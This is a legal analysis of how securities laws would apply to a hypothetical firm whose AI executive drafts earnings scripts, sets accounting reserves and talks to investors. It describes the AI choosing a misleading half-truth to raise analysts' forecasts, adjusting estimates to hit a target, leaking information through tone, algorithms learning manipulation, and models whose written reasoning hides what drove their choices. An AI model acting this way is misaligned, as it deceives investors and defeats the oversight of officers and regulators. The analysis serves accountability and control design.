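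The Court held that a judge must consider all the alleged facts together, and that the guilty explanation must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent one. Justice Antonin Scalia thought a tie should not be enough. If a jade falcon disappears from a room that only A and B could enter, he argued, nobody would say there was a strong inference that B took it. The majority disagreed, so a tie at this stage goes to the investors.

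An AI executive may have found a misleading comparison that raised its score without any human noticing. Courts have rarely had to consider this innocent explanation, but for a small slip about saws, it may well be more convincing than a deliberate plan. However, a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint looks mainly at the facts investors allege. If Alder had never said publicly that an AI wrote its scripts, the judge might reasonably assume that its executives wrote them. A company that advertises its AI executive could raise the innocent explanation more easily.

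Notebaert had apparently not sold any shares, and Tellabs argued that he therefore had no motive. The Supreme Court said that a personal financial motive can weigh heavily but that investors can proceed without one. An AI executive owns no shares, but investors could point to the target it was given. If a board rewarded the system for a higher share price just before issuing shares, the system would have something like a motive, and the board would have a motive of its own.

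### When only the AI had the facts

A company has no mind, so courts look for scienter in the people who act for it. This is simple when a chief executive lies. In Tellabs, a jury could find that Notebaert, the chief executive, had scienter and treat the company as having it too. Courts disagree about whether a company has scienter when the person who spoke was innocent but others in the company knew the truth.

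The federal appeals court in New Orleans takes a narrow view. In Southland (2004), it considered the knowledge of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or language for it, rather than the combined knowledge of all the company's employees. In a 2014 suit against Omnicare, separate from the Supreme Court case about the company's opinions, the appeals court in Cincinnati also counted senior managers or directors who recklessly disregarded or tolerated a false statement after the company issued it.

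The appeals courts in New York and Chicago sometimes let investors sue a company without identifying the guilty person. When the Tellabs case returned to the Chicago court in 2008, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that somebody senior enough to know better must have approved it, even if investors can't say who. But he didn't think courts should find an intent to deceive by combining one employee's knowledge with another's innocent words. A junior employee's mistake can end up in a chief executive's speech without anybody intending fraud.

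A few judges have gone further. In the WorldCom litigation, a federal trial court in New York said in 2005 that a company's collective knowledge and intent could establish scienter, without proof that any one employee had it. Outside securities law, a well-known precedent for combining employees' knowledge is a 1987 criminal case against the Bank of New England over unreported cash withdrawals. The appeals court in Boston reasoned that a bank should not escape liability just because it had divided the relevant facts among its staff.

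Suppose that only Alder's AI executive had looked at the saw orders, and the finance chief approved the script without any reason for suspicion:

| How the court finds a company's scienter | Likely result for Alder |
|---|---|
| It looks at officials who made, approved or supplied the statement | No scienter |
| It also counts senior managers who tolerated the statement later | None, unless one learned the truth and did nothing |
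| It infers that somebody senior must have known | None for a 4% fall in saw orders |
| It adds up what employees knew | None, because no employee knew |

Even the most generous approach fails, although Alder is in one way worse off than a company with a careless staff. At an ordinary company, an order clerk may know that saw sales are down while a speechwriter knows what the script says, and neither knows both. Alder's AI executive had both the order data and the sentence, and its scoring model had predicted how leaving out the fall would affect forecasts. A court would only have to decide that what the AI had counts as what Alder knew, without combining what different people knew.

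Agency law normally treats an agent's knowledge as the principal's, but an influential summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, says that a computer program cannot be an agent. A court could instead treat the AI's data as a company file. A file that nobody opened is poor evidence of intent, but it may help to show recklessness if an officer had a duty to open it.

Posner's SUV example also becomes weaker, because it assumes that senior people approve a dramatic announcement before it goes out. If Alder's AI executive published an absurd sales figure without approval, the size of the error would suggest a malfunction more than a fraud.

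In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), trading software made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a failure in Quoine's systems. A Singapore court had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*. That can work for software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer decided in advance what it would do, but nobody who trained or installed Alder's language model had decided anything about saws.

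### What the logs can show

When investors accuse a human chief executive of deception, much of the argument is about what the executive remembers and is willing to admit. Alder's AI executive could leave far better evidence. Suppose its logs contain two drafts that are identical except for one sentence. The draft with the 4% fall in saw orders is predicted to raise analysts' forecasts for the year by 9 cents, and the draft with the misleading comparison is predicted to raise them by 14. The system kept the second. A human speechwriter would hardly ever write down that an omission should add five cents to forecasts.

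That entry would be good evidence that the omission mattered, though the scoring model may be wrong about the exact amount. It would show what the system selected for but would not prove that any person wanted the omission. To prove that, investors would need something like an instruction from the finance chief to keep saws out of the script, or a record that the chief had opened the page with the two scores. An instruction to "beat the consensus" would prove much less, since nearly every company wants to do that.

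An expert could also rerun the system, which is impossible with a person's decision. If it hid the saw orders in 70% of runs when told to raise forecasts, but in 10% when told to bring them close to Alder's own estimate, the instruction to raise forecasts would be the likely cause. But the expert would need the same model, data and settings, and suppliers withdraw old models. Alder has to preserve its records once investors sue, but it may have deleted the drafts by then.

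A court should treat the system's written reasoning with more caution. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other plausible reasons. Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions in a similar 2025 test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. These models are old now, but the tests show that a court should not clear Alder just because the AI's log explains its choice of comparison as "clearer for listeners". An apparent confession could also be unreliable, so the court should check either kind of explanation against repeated runs.

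Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest organising such evidence by treating a system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. They aim to trace responsibility to the people who built and used the system without treating the AI as a person. At Alder, the predictions and the weak filter would help show what the owners could have learned and prevented. The goal would be weaker evidence, since honest companies also try to raise forecasts. A court bound by Hochfelder would still need to find scienter in a human being.

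Private investors may not get the AI's logs in time to support their complaint. The 1995 law normally halts the exchange of evidence until the judge has decided whether to dismiss the case, so investors need a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the logs. They usually rely on accounts from former employees instead. The shareholders in Tellabs added references to 27 confidential sources after their first complaint failed. If an AI executive replaces the communications team, fewer people will be able to describe how the company chose its words. The SEC can demand the logs before it sues and does not have to meet the strong-inference test.

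### Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

Researchers have already produced trading algorithms that behave like manipulators although nobody told them to. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes simulations in which an algorithm traded shares and also held a contract whose value depended on the average trading price. Its designers rewarded it only for profit. It learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average, because it gained more on the contract than it lost on the shares.

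For example, a trader who has agreed to sell a million shares at the day's average price might buy aggressively and lose $100,000 on those purchases. If the buying lifts the average by 50 cents, the contract pays an extra $500,000. A human who did this on purpose would plausibly be breaking the law. In the simulations, two different training methods produced this behaviour.

The legal difficulty is the same as at Alder, because manipulation law also requires intent, and the designers intended only to make money. A system rewarded for raising analysts' forecasts could learn to use half-truths in the same way. The simulations are weaker evidence that it would, since trading for a known payoff is much easier to learn than influencing analysts four times a year.

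The main statute against manipulation, section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act, fits a case against Alder poorly if the case is based on speech. The statute forbids a series of *transactions* that creates active trading or moves a price, if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell, and a script is not a transaction even if it moves the price. The statute could matter if the AI executive also ran Alder's share buybacks and timed purchases to push the price up, but the trades would then be the violation.

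A neighbouring provision, section 9(a)(4), covers misleading statements made to induce trading. It applies only to brokers, dealers and people buying or selling the security, so it could cover Alder during a share issue or buyback but not on an ordinary earnings call. Rule 10b-5 has no such limit, which is why most cases about what companies say rely on it.

### Whether the intent requirement should change

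Hall's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), a five-part series by a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues that securities law relies on tracing events to particular people and judging their intent and control. AI agents that plan and act for long periods without human direction make both difficult. Hall wants Congress to act promptly, in contrast to the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators tried with crypto. One instalment is titled "The vanishing defendant". Alder's case lacks a guilty mind rather than a defendant, because Alder plainly made the statement.

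Other lawyers are more confident in existing rules. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds that accountability generally runs to the people and companies behind an agent. It cites a California statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and a June 2026 presidential order that prioritizes prosecuting bad actors who use AI agents. But the order targets people who already have bad intentions, and the law firm Jones Walker calls the California statute narrow because it leaves other defences in place and does not create strict liability. Stopping Alder from blaming its AI for the harm would not prove that anyone at Alder meant to deceive.

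Recklessness is the better argument for leaving the law alone. As companies learn more about how these systems fail, ignoring the danger becomes harder to excuse. El and Zou found that training on an audience's approval can increase misrepresentation. A board that had read this finding, and then trained its system on analysts' approval without checking for half-truths, might be reckless even if it never saw the script. Investors would have to persuade a court to look for recklessness in how the board set up the system, but courts usually ask what somebody knew about a particular statement. A claim of recklessness is also likely to fail against a careful company whose system misleads investors anyway, which defenders of the present law may regard as the right result.

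The gap is wider in criminal law. An article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise its revenue and obey the law. The agent starts inflating bills to the government without any employee knowing. The article argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict anybody, and predicts that they would turn to civil laws that demand less proof of a guilty mind. Rule 10b-5 would be of limited use, since even civil cases under it require scienter.

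Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a sliding scale of liability. The standard would depend on why the company used the AI, how it designed the system, how independently the system acted, how closely people supervised it, and how predictable the harm was. A company that let an autonomous system prepare documents for an initial public offering without real safeguards would be strictly liable. A company that used AI under close supervision to help draft routine disclosures from verified historical data would be liable only if it acted with scienter.

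This would reward Alder's officers for checking the AI executive's work, whereas the safe harbor's knowledge test rewards them for staying away. But the two examples are at opposite ends of the scale, and Alder, with routine earnings calls and very little supervision, is in between and could not easily tell beforehand which standard applied. The SEC probably couldn't adopt the strict end of the scale for Rule 10b-5 on its own, because Hochfelder based the scienter requirement on the wording of the statute that authorizes the rule, and the SEC cannot rewrite a statute.

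Senator Mark Warner's FAIRR Act, introduced in December 2023, would have amended the statute to make anyone who deployed an AI liable for its violations of securities law, without proof of scienter, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg points out that this amounts to a negligence standard. Choudhuri objects that holding people responsible for conduct they could not have foreseen would discourage useful AI. The exception for reasonable steps should protect many of those people, however. The bill expired when that session of Congress ended in January 2025.

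Congress could also make a smaller change by keeping the scienter requirement but letting courts treat information that an AI used to choose a statement as information the company knew. Alder could then no longer defend the sentence about saws by saying that no employee had looked at the orders. The meaning of "used" would matter a lot, because an AI executive may have access to every file in the company. If access alone counted as knowledge, almost any error would look deliberate. If only information in the drafting logs counted, companies would have a reason to log less, so Congress would also have to require them to keep those records.

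## Other rules that could catch an AI executive: negligence, signatures and controls

If nobody at Alder knew that saw orders had fallen, a suit under Rule 10b-5 could fail for lack of scienter even though the AI executive had the figures. Under some other rules, the SEC only has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care, and under a few, a company is liable however careful it was. But many of these rules apply only to particular documents, and investors cannot enforce most of them.

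| United States rule | What it forbids or requires | State of mind | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Forbids material misstatements and half-truths in the registration statement for a share offering | None for the company; directors and other signers must prove they took care | Investors who bought the offered shares |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the same act | Forbids obtaining money through a material misstatement, or practices that deceive buyers, in an offer or sale | Negligence | SEC |
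| Section 13(b)(2) of the Exchange Act | Requires accurate books and adequate accounting controls | None | SEC |
| Rule 13a-15 | Requires procedures that bring reportable information to management in time | None | SEC |
| Officer certifications | Require the top executive and finance officers to vouch for annual and quarterly reports | Partly depends on what the officer knew | SEC; prosecutors if the officer knew the report was false |
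| Control-person liability | Makes those who control a violator share its liability | Good faith or justified ignorance is a defence | Investors and SEC |
| Pay recovery | Makes officers return pay based on misstated results | None for the officer | Company, stock exchange and SEC |
| Regulation FD | Forbids giving material news privately to selected investors or market professionals | Depends on whether the disclosure was intentional | SEC |

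### Companies that found the missing penny

The closest precedents for act (a), the cut to Alder's warranty reserve, come from the SEC's EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to look for signs of earnings management. The SEC (2020) announced the first two cases that September, against the carpet maker Interface and the bank Fulton Financial.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Interface, Inc* (2020) describes how Interface closed its books for the third quarter of 2015, when analysts expected 31 cents a share:

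1. A draft of the accounts showed EPS two cents short.
2. The controller, who ran the accounting department, told his staff to find "a pick up of about 740k". They cut the recorded cost of a share award by $628,000.
3. On the same day, he added only $100,000 to the reserve for managers' bonuses, although the company's own forecasts called for about $1.67 million.
4. EPS was still slightly short, so he and the finance chief reversed $225,000 that the company had set aside for a consultant's bonus. This added 0.2 cents, just enough to round up to 31.

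Interface should have reported EPS of 27 cents. The last entry added 0.2 cents, as did act (a). Interface made unsupported entries in five consecutive quarters. In one of them, when sales were weak, the controller raised the recorded value of an insurance policy by $210,000, writing "Think we are gonna need that cash surrender value".

The finance chief of the pest control company Rollins worked more systematically, using a spreadsheet that calculated how to change EPS by one cent by adjusting reserves, according to Cooley PubCo (2022). An executive had given him the spreadsheet to avoid surprises at the end of a quarter. In early 2016 he cut the reserve for termite claims by $1.3 million and reduced others, which raised EPS from 14 cents to 15. In another quarter, an employee told him that reaching the consensus would take about another $1.2 million, and he kept cutting reserves until EPS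 matched it. An AI executive could do the same calculation across every estimate in the company.

At Gentex, which makes car parts, the amount was even smaller than Alder's $250,000. Cooley PubCo (2023) reports that the chief accounting officer set aside $300,000 for a new bonus plan, realised this would make the company miss the consensus by a penny, and cut it to $100,000 the next day. He explained in an email that he "had to reduce in order to keep .27 per share". His boss replied that it was a good call, and Gentex later promoted them both.

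The other two companies managed the timing of costs. Fulton kept an allowance for losses during two good quarters, contrary to the method described in its filings, and reversed it when it needed another penny of earnings per share. The SEC (2021) found that Healthcare Services Group, which provides housekeeping and dining services to care facilities, had recorded the cost of legal settlements too late.

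| | Negligence-based fraud charge | Company's penalty | Individuals' penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, 2020 | Yes | $5 million | $70,000 and $45,000 |
| Fulton, 2020 | No | $1.5 million | None |
| Healthcare Services, 2021 | Yes | $6 million | $50,000 and $10,000 |
| Rollins, 2022 | Yes | $8 million | $100,000 |
| Gentex, 2023 | No | $4 million | $75,000 |

The SEC also charged all five companies with failures in their reporting, books and accounting controls, which did not require proof that any of them intended to deceive investors. All five settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided whether the SEC was right about these small adjustments.

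In these cases, the SEC objected mainly that nobody had done the required accounting analysis or documented a reason for the entries. The SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022) makes both points about Rollins. Alder would have a good defence if its tools were breaking less often and Alder had found this before looking at the consensus forecast. If its AI executive instead started from the missing fifth of a cent, the case would look much like Gentex.

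The penalties might not deter a system that weighs only financial gains and losses. On the most favorable estimate, meeting the forecast raises Alder's share price by 1.6%, which adds $64 million to its market value, while the largest of these penalties was $8 million. Human officers also risk their careers. Interface's controller lost the right to prepare public companies' accounts for at least three years. The SEC cannot impose a similar ban on software, so it could only order Alder to stop using the system or to supervise it properly.

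The SEC may also be less interested in such cases now. Its enforcement leaders rank record-keeping and control failures without fraud below fraud itself, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The SEC brought a total of 456 enforcement actions in its 2025 fiscal year, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years. But it still brings accounting cases. Its enforcement director since May 2026, David Woodcock, is a former auditor who has made financial reporting a priority. Early in 2026 the SEC settled with a manufacturer over false entries in its inventory system, charging it only with failures in its books and controls.

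### Carelessness under section 17(a)

Peter Aaron supervised sales staff at a brokerage firm. Two of them were making false claims about a company whose shares they were selling, and Aaron did not stop them even after the company's lawyer told him. In Aaron v. SEC (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1), but not under section 17(a)(2) or (3). The wording of those two parts covers what a seller said and how its conduct affected buyers, and does not mention intent.

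This would help the SEC with Alder's half-truth about saw orders, because it would not need to show that the finance chief knew about the fall. It could argue that, before the call, a reasonable company would have had somebody check which years were being compared. Orrick's *Investor Relations and Generative AI* (2023) warned investor relations teams that mere negligence with AI can lead to fraud allegations.

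The deception still has to occur in an offer or sale of securities, and under section 17(a)(2) the violator has to obtain money or property by means of it. That is easier to show than it sounds, because Alder would not have to be raising money from the public. Many listed companies have employee share plans, and Interface had registered shares for its plan in a document that automatically incorporated its later quarterly reports. According to the SEC's order, Interface's controller and finance chief each also sold more than $130,000 of its shares.

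### Offering documents

Section 11 comes closest to strict liability. If Alder sells new shares with a registration statement that contains a material misstatement, it has to compensate buyers even if nobody was careless. Listed companies' registration statements often incorporate their quarterly reports, so section 11 could apply to act (a). It would rarely apply to act (c), because registration statements don't usually incorporate earnings call scripts.

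Suppose Alder sells 10 million new shares at $40, and the price falls to $38 after the company corrects the warranty reserve. The buyers can claim up to $20 million. Alder can reduce that sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. If it shows that the reserve accounted for only ten cents of the $2 fall, it owes $1 million. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, the investors have to prove what the deception cost them.

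Investors have to show that their shares came from that offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Slack v. Pirani (2023). That is hard for anyone who bought on the stock exchange, where the 10 million new shares mix with 100 million old ones. The warranty reserve is also an estimate, and courts often treat estimates as opinions, so under Omnicare investors would have to show more than that the figure was wrong. A log showing that the AI executive worked backwards from the consensus forecast would be good evidence for them, even if no employee had read it.

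Directors and officers who signed the registration statement can escape liability for its unaudited parts by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe them. Signing without reading does not meet that test. In a 1968 case about BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, a director had signed a loose signature page without knowing that it belonged to a registration statement. The court held him liable even though he had joined the board only weeks before the offering. A director who relied on an AI executive's assurance that the figures were correct would be in a similar position.

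### Records and controls

The books-and-records rule sets no minimum dollar amount. A company must keep records in "reasonable detail", which the statute defines as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in managing their own affairs. Act (a) could therefore break the rule even if $250,000 were immaterial. The internal controls rule requires reasonable assurance that the accounts follow accounting standards.

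At Interface, staff who did not know the accounting standards well posted entries based on an email or a spoken order. An AI executive would know the standards and could write a convincing justification for every entry. Its records would look much better than Interface's but could be less reliable as evidence. During the SEC's investigation, Interface employees supplied documents that appeared to support entries, although no such support had existed when the entries were made. An AI executive could write that support in seconds before posting an entry, so the document would be correctly dated.

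A better control would be to keep the target from whoever makes the estimate. Alder could have one system estimate repair costs from the repair data, without access to analysts' forecasts or the draft EPS. A different system could prepare the accounts, and a person would have to approve any change to the estimate. This would stop the first system from adjusting its estimate to meet the target, though it could still make honest errors.

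In 2024 a federal trial court in New York decided that "internal accounting controls" means controls over financial accounting, so that requirement probably doesn't cover how Alder chooses a call script. Rule 13a-15 is broader. It requires disclosure controls, which are procedures for giving managers the information that the company must report, early enough for them to decide what to disclose.

The SEC used that rule in 2021 against First American, a property insurance company. Its executives had made public statements about a weakness in its computer security without knowing that its security staff had found it months earlier. First American paid about $488,000 because the information had not reached the executives, though the SEC did not accuse them of lying. At Alder, news of the fall in saw orders reached the AI executive and went no further. If Alder had to report that fall, the SEC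 could bring a similar case without deciding whether software can know something.

Hall questions whether the US disclosure system can cope with AI whose behavior the companies using it cannot fully predict. Companies that design procedures for people generally assume that a check that worked last quarter will work again. Alder's system might behave differently after an update or a new target, so Alder would have to repeat the tests each time.

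### What a signature has to cover

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's principal executive and finance officers must each certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. Nobody else may sign for them, even with a power of attorney, so an AI executive cannot certify reports on their behalf. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was willful.

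In the same certificate, the officers state that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, have evaluated them, and have designed them so that material information reaches the officers. An officer who has arranged not to see the AI executive's forecasts would have trouble signing that part honestly, even though the words "to their knowledge" seem to favor an officer who never looks.

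For the signature to mean something when an AI prepares the accounts, the officer would have to do at least four things each quarter:

- look at every estimate that changed after the system first calculated EPS, and find out why it changed;
- have somebody who doesn't know the target recalculate the estimates that moved EPS past the consensus forecast;
- compare the system's own forecast with the company's guidance, although guidance is usually outside the certified report;
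- be able to delay the report, and do so if the logs are missing.

This list is an inference from the certificate's wording and from how the penny cases happened; the law does not set it out. Rollins's finance chief signed and certified the quarterly reports containing the figures he had adjusted, so a certificate adds little if the same person signs it and makes the entries.

Executives may be too trusting to do these checks. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* describes a Workiva survey of executives in finance, auditing and sustainability. In it, 84% were somewhat or very confident that AI output in an annual report was accurate without human review, yet 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells financial reporting software and benefits from this kind of worry.

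The certificates do not cover earnings calls. If the SEC adopts its proposal for half-yearly reporting, officers at companies that choose it would certify two reports a year instead of four. As Atkins noted, the proposal would not affect how often companies hold calls. Alder's AI executive could therefore speak to investors every quarter while a human certified the figures only every six months.

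### Taking back pay and holding controllers liable

Officers who certify false accounts by mistake may still lose money. Under SEC rules from 2022, listed companies must recover excess incentive pay from executive officers after correcting their accounts, whether or not the officers were at fault. The rules cover pay that depended on a financial measure or the share price and was received in the three years before the company had to make the correction. Suppose Alder's finance chief received $500,000 because EPS reached 50 cents and would have received $300,000 at 49. If Alder later restates that quarter at 49 cents, the finance chief must return $200,000, even if the AI executive made the entry alone.

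An older rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recover a year's bonuses and share-sale profits from the chief executive and finance chief, but only if the restatement resulted from misconduct. In 2016 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the misconduct need not be their own. It is untested whether an AI executive's choice of accounting entry can count as misconduct. Both rules encourage officers to check the system, but only if the officers have pay to lose. A company that replaced its finance chief with software would weaken that incentive.

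Control-person liability applies to those who control a person who breaks the law. An AI is not a legal person, so the violator would have to be Alder. If a Rule 10b-5 claim against Alder fails for lack of scienter, a claim against whoever controls Alder fails too. Section 11 is more promising for investors, since Alder can violate it without fault. A controlling shareholder would then also be liable, unless it neither knew the relevant facts nor had reasonable grounds to suspect them.

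### Private chats and Regulation FD

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") limits what Alder's AI executive can tell individual investors in act (d). It covers private disclosures to brokers, fund managers and other market professionals, and to shareholders who seem likely to trade on the information. If a company gives one of them material news that isn't public, it must publish the news at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, or promptly if it wasn't. The rule does not apply to an initial public offering (Free Writings, 2023).

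Alder doesn't break the rule by stressing different facts to different investors, as long as all the facts are already public. In 2005 a federal court dismissed an SEC case against the software company Siebel Systems, whose finance chief had sounded more positive in private than in public. The court thought the SEC had examined his wording too closely.

Hints about earnings are much riskier. When Regulation FD was new, the SEC warned that even implicit private guidance on an analyst's forecast would probably violate it, according to FindLaw's *New Regulation FD Prohibits Selective Disclosure* (2000). In 2022, AT&T paid $6.25 million to settle a case that combined private conversations with something like act (b). The SEC said investor relations staff had called analysts at about 20 firms to get them to lower their revenue forecasts, so that AT&T would not miss the consensus.

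An AI executive could also leak information without stating it. Suppose it can see Alder's orders and sounds slightly less confident about saws when orders fall. A hedge fund's software could ask it the same question in a hundred ways every day and watch for the change. The pattern could be material even if no single answer looked material. Bauer and Langenbucher's *Agentic AI, corporate communication, and market integrity* proposes separating public from confidential data, which would stop this leak. The chatbot could then answer only from published documents, so investors would have less reason to talk to it.

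The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation FD* (2021) could cover a chatbot's answers even if software isn't a "person acting on behalf of an issuer." That term covers senior officials, and other officers, employees and agents who regularly talk to investors, so a program probably doesn't fit. But the rule also applies to disclosures by the company itself, and it would be odd to deny that a chatbot on Alder's own website speaks for Alder. Bauer and Langenbucher want regulators to treat such answers as the company's own. A company can already be responsible for a message that no executive typed. In a 2024 case, the betting company DraftKings paid $200,000 after its public relations firm posted sales news on the chief executive's personal social media accounts.

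Alder also could not easily defend itself by claiming that the chatbot had disobeyed orders. The rule excludes disclosures by an officer, director, employee or agent who breaches a duty of trust to the company. According to PwC's *Section 101. Rule 100*, SEC staff apply this exclusion to officials who speak to investors without authority. The exclusion could hardly cover the chatbot, because software owes no duty of trust.

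The larger gap concerns timing. In eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions*, which gives the text in force in July 2026, a disclosure is intentional if "the person making the disclosure" knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and not public. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company generally has 24 hours to make the information public, or until the next day's trading starts if that is later. But this period begins only when a senior official learns of the disclosure. If an AI executive reveals next quarter's profit in a chat that no official reads, a court might find that the disclosure was not intentional, because no person made it, and that the period never began. The SEC could argue that Alder was reckless to run unmonitored chats. Alder could avoid the problem by publishing every answer at the same time as it sends it, with the investor's name removed.

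### European and British rules

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation avoids much of the argument about intent. It forbids a person, including a company, from spreading information that gives false or misleading signals about a share if they "knew, or ought to have known" that the information was false or misleading. If Alder's shares traded in Paris, the French regulator could argue that Alder ought to have known what was in its own order data. Member states must set the maximum fine for companies at no less than €15 million or 15% of annual revenue.

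Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, note that the regulation's drafters had human decisions and automated trading in mind, so AI poses new challenges. Bauer and Langenbucher consider the existing rules adequate but want regulators to spell out what they expect, including auditable records and human oversight of market-sensitive messages. The "ought to have known" test supports their view that the rules are adequate when a comparison is false or misleading, but it would do less about a script that is accurate and cheerful in tone.

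Act (b) would be riskier in Europe than in the United States, because European companies must publish inside information as soon as possible. ACA Global's *The AI Insider Problem* summarises the British definition, which is similar to the EU's, as precise, non-public information about a company that would probably affect its share price significantly. An internal forecast of 55 cents could qualify if the company's guidance was 50 to 52 cents. Since June 5, 2026, an EU company cannot delay publishing inside information that contrasts with its latest public statement on the same subject.

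European regulators have also looked at the private calls that companies hold with analysts shortly before the end of a reporting period. Share prices moved sharply after some of these calls, but investigations found no violations, according to A-Team Insight's *ESMA Good Practices Statement Hides a Warning on Pre-Close Calls*. Proving what an analyst learned from a call is hard, but an AI executive's transcripts would make it easier if the company kept them.

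The UK kept the market abuse rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can order a company to compensate investors. In 2017 the supermarket chain Tesco agreed to pay about £85 million plus interest over a trading update that overstated its expected profit. The regulator did not suggest that Tesco's board knew or should have known that the update was wrong, but some people below board level did know about the problem. The case was brought under an earlier version of the rules, which had a similar test. Applying the test when only software had the facts would go further than the Tesco case, though the wording "ought to have known" could allow it.

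British investors who sue for themselves have a harder task. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act, a company is liable for a misleading statement in its published information only if a person with managerial responsibilities knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. In an ordinary company, those people are the directors. If Alder were British and no director had known about the saw orders or been reckless, the investors would lose, even if an investor relations manager had known the truth. The rules for prospectuses, which took full effect on January 19, 2026, are stricter. Those responsible for a prospectus must generally show that they reasonably believed what it said, although properly labelled forecasts get more protection.

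The EU's AI Act adds a ban that does not depend on securities law. Since February 2, 2025, it has forbidden AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that anyone wanted to harm investors. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The ban can apply to an American company if people in the EU use its AI's output.

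An optimised call script that costs a buyer a few cents a share would probably not cause significant harm, and ordinary persuasion is lawful. Act (d) is a better fit if the system exploits a retiree's fear of missing out to sell them far more shares than they can afford. Even then, the ban would miss most of the influence, because in Google DeepMind's experiment a model told not to deceive anyone was almost as persuasive as one told to manipulate people.

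### What a board owes when it delegates

Directors can delegate work to an AI executive, but they remain responsible for overseeing the company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a director must be a human. Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors, on the company's behalf, for failing in their duty of oversight. They must prove bad faith, for example by showing that the board made no effort to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

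A board that let an AI executive speak to investors and never asked for reports on its errors could face a similar claim. A board that received reports but misjudged them would probably be safe, so the duty is useful mainly against total neglect. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which focuses on AI's effects on employees, describes the broader duty to act in a company's best interests as flexible enough to cover AI but rarely enforced.

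British and Australian courts have asked more of directors. In a 1999 case about the collapse of Barings Bank, an English court said that directors who delegate must still understand the business well enough to supervise it. An Australian court ruled in 2011 that directors of the shopping-centre group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, but the court said they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error.

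Supervision at Alder would start with the system's target, because a board that rewards the system for meeting the consensus forecast gives it a reason to cut the reserve. The board would also need to name an officer with the power to stop the system, and to have internal auditors report directly to the board on entries that moved EPS past a forecast. An approval step is useful only if the person approving has time to refuse. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority criticised companies for relying too much on automated tools that trigger important steps in handling inside information without giving anyone a meaningful chance to reconsider.

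Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on information from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but it does not mention software. Directors who accepted an AI executive's report directly could argue that it was a company record, but they would have a stronger defense if an officer had tested the system and presented the findings to them.
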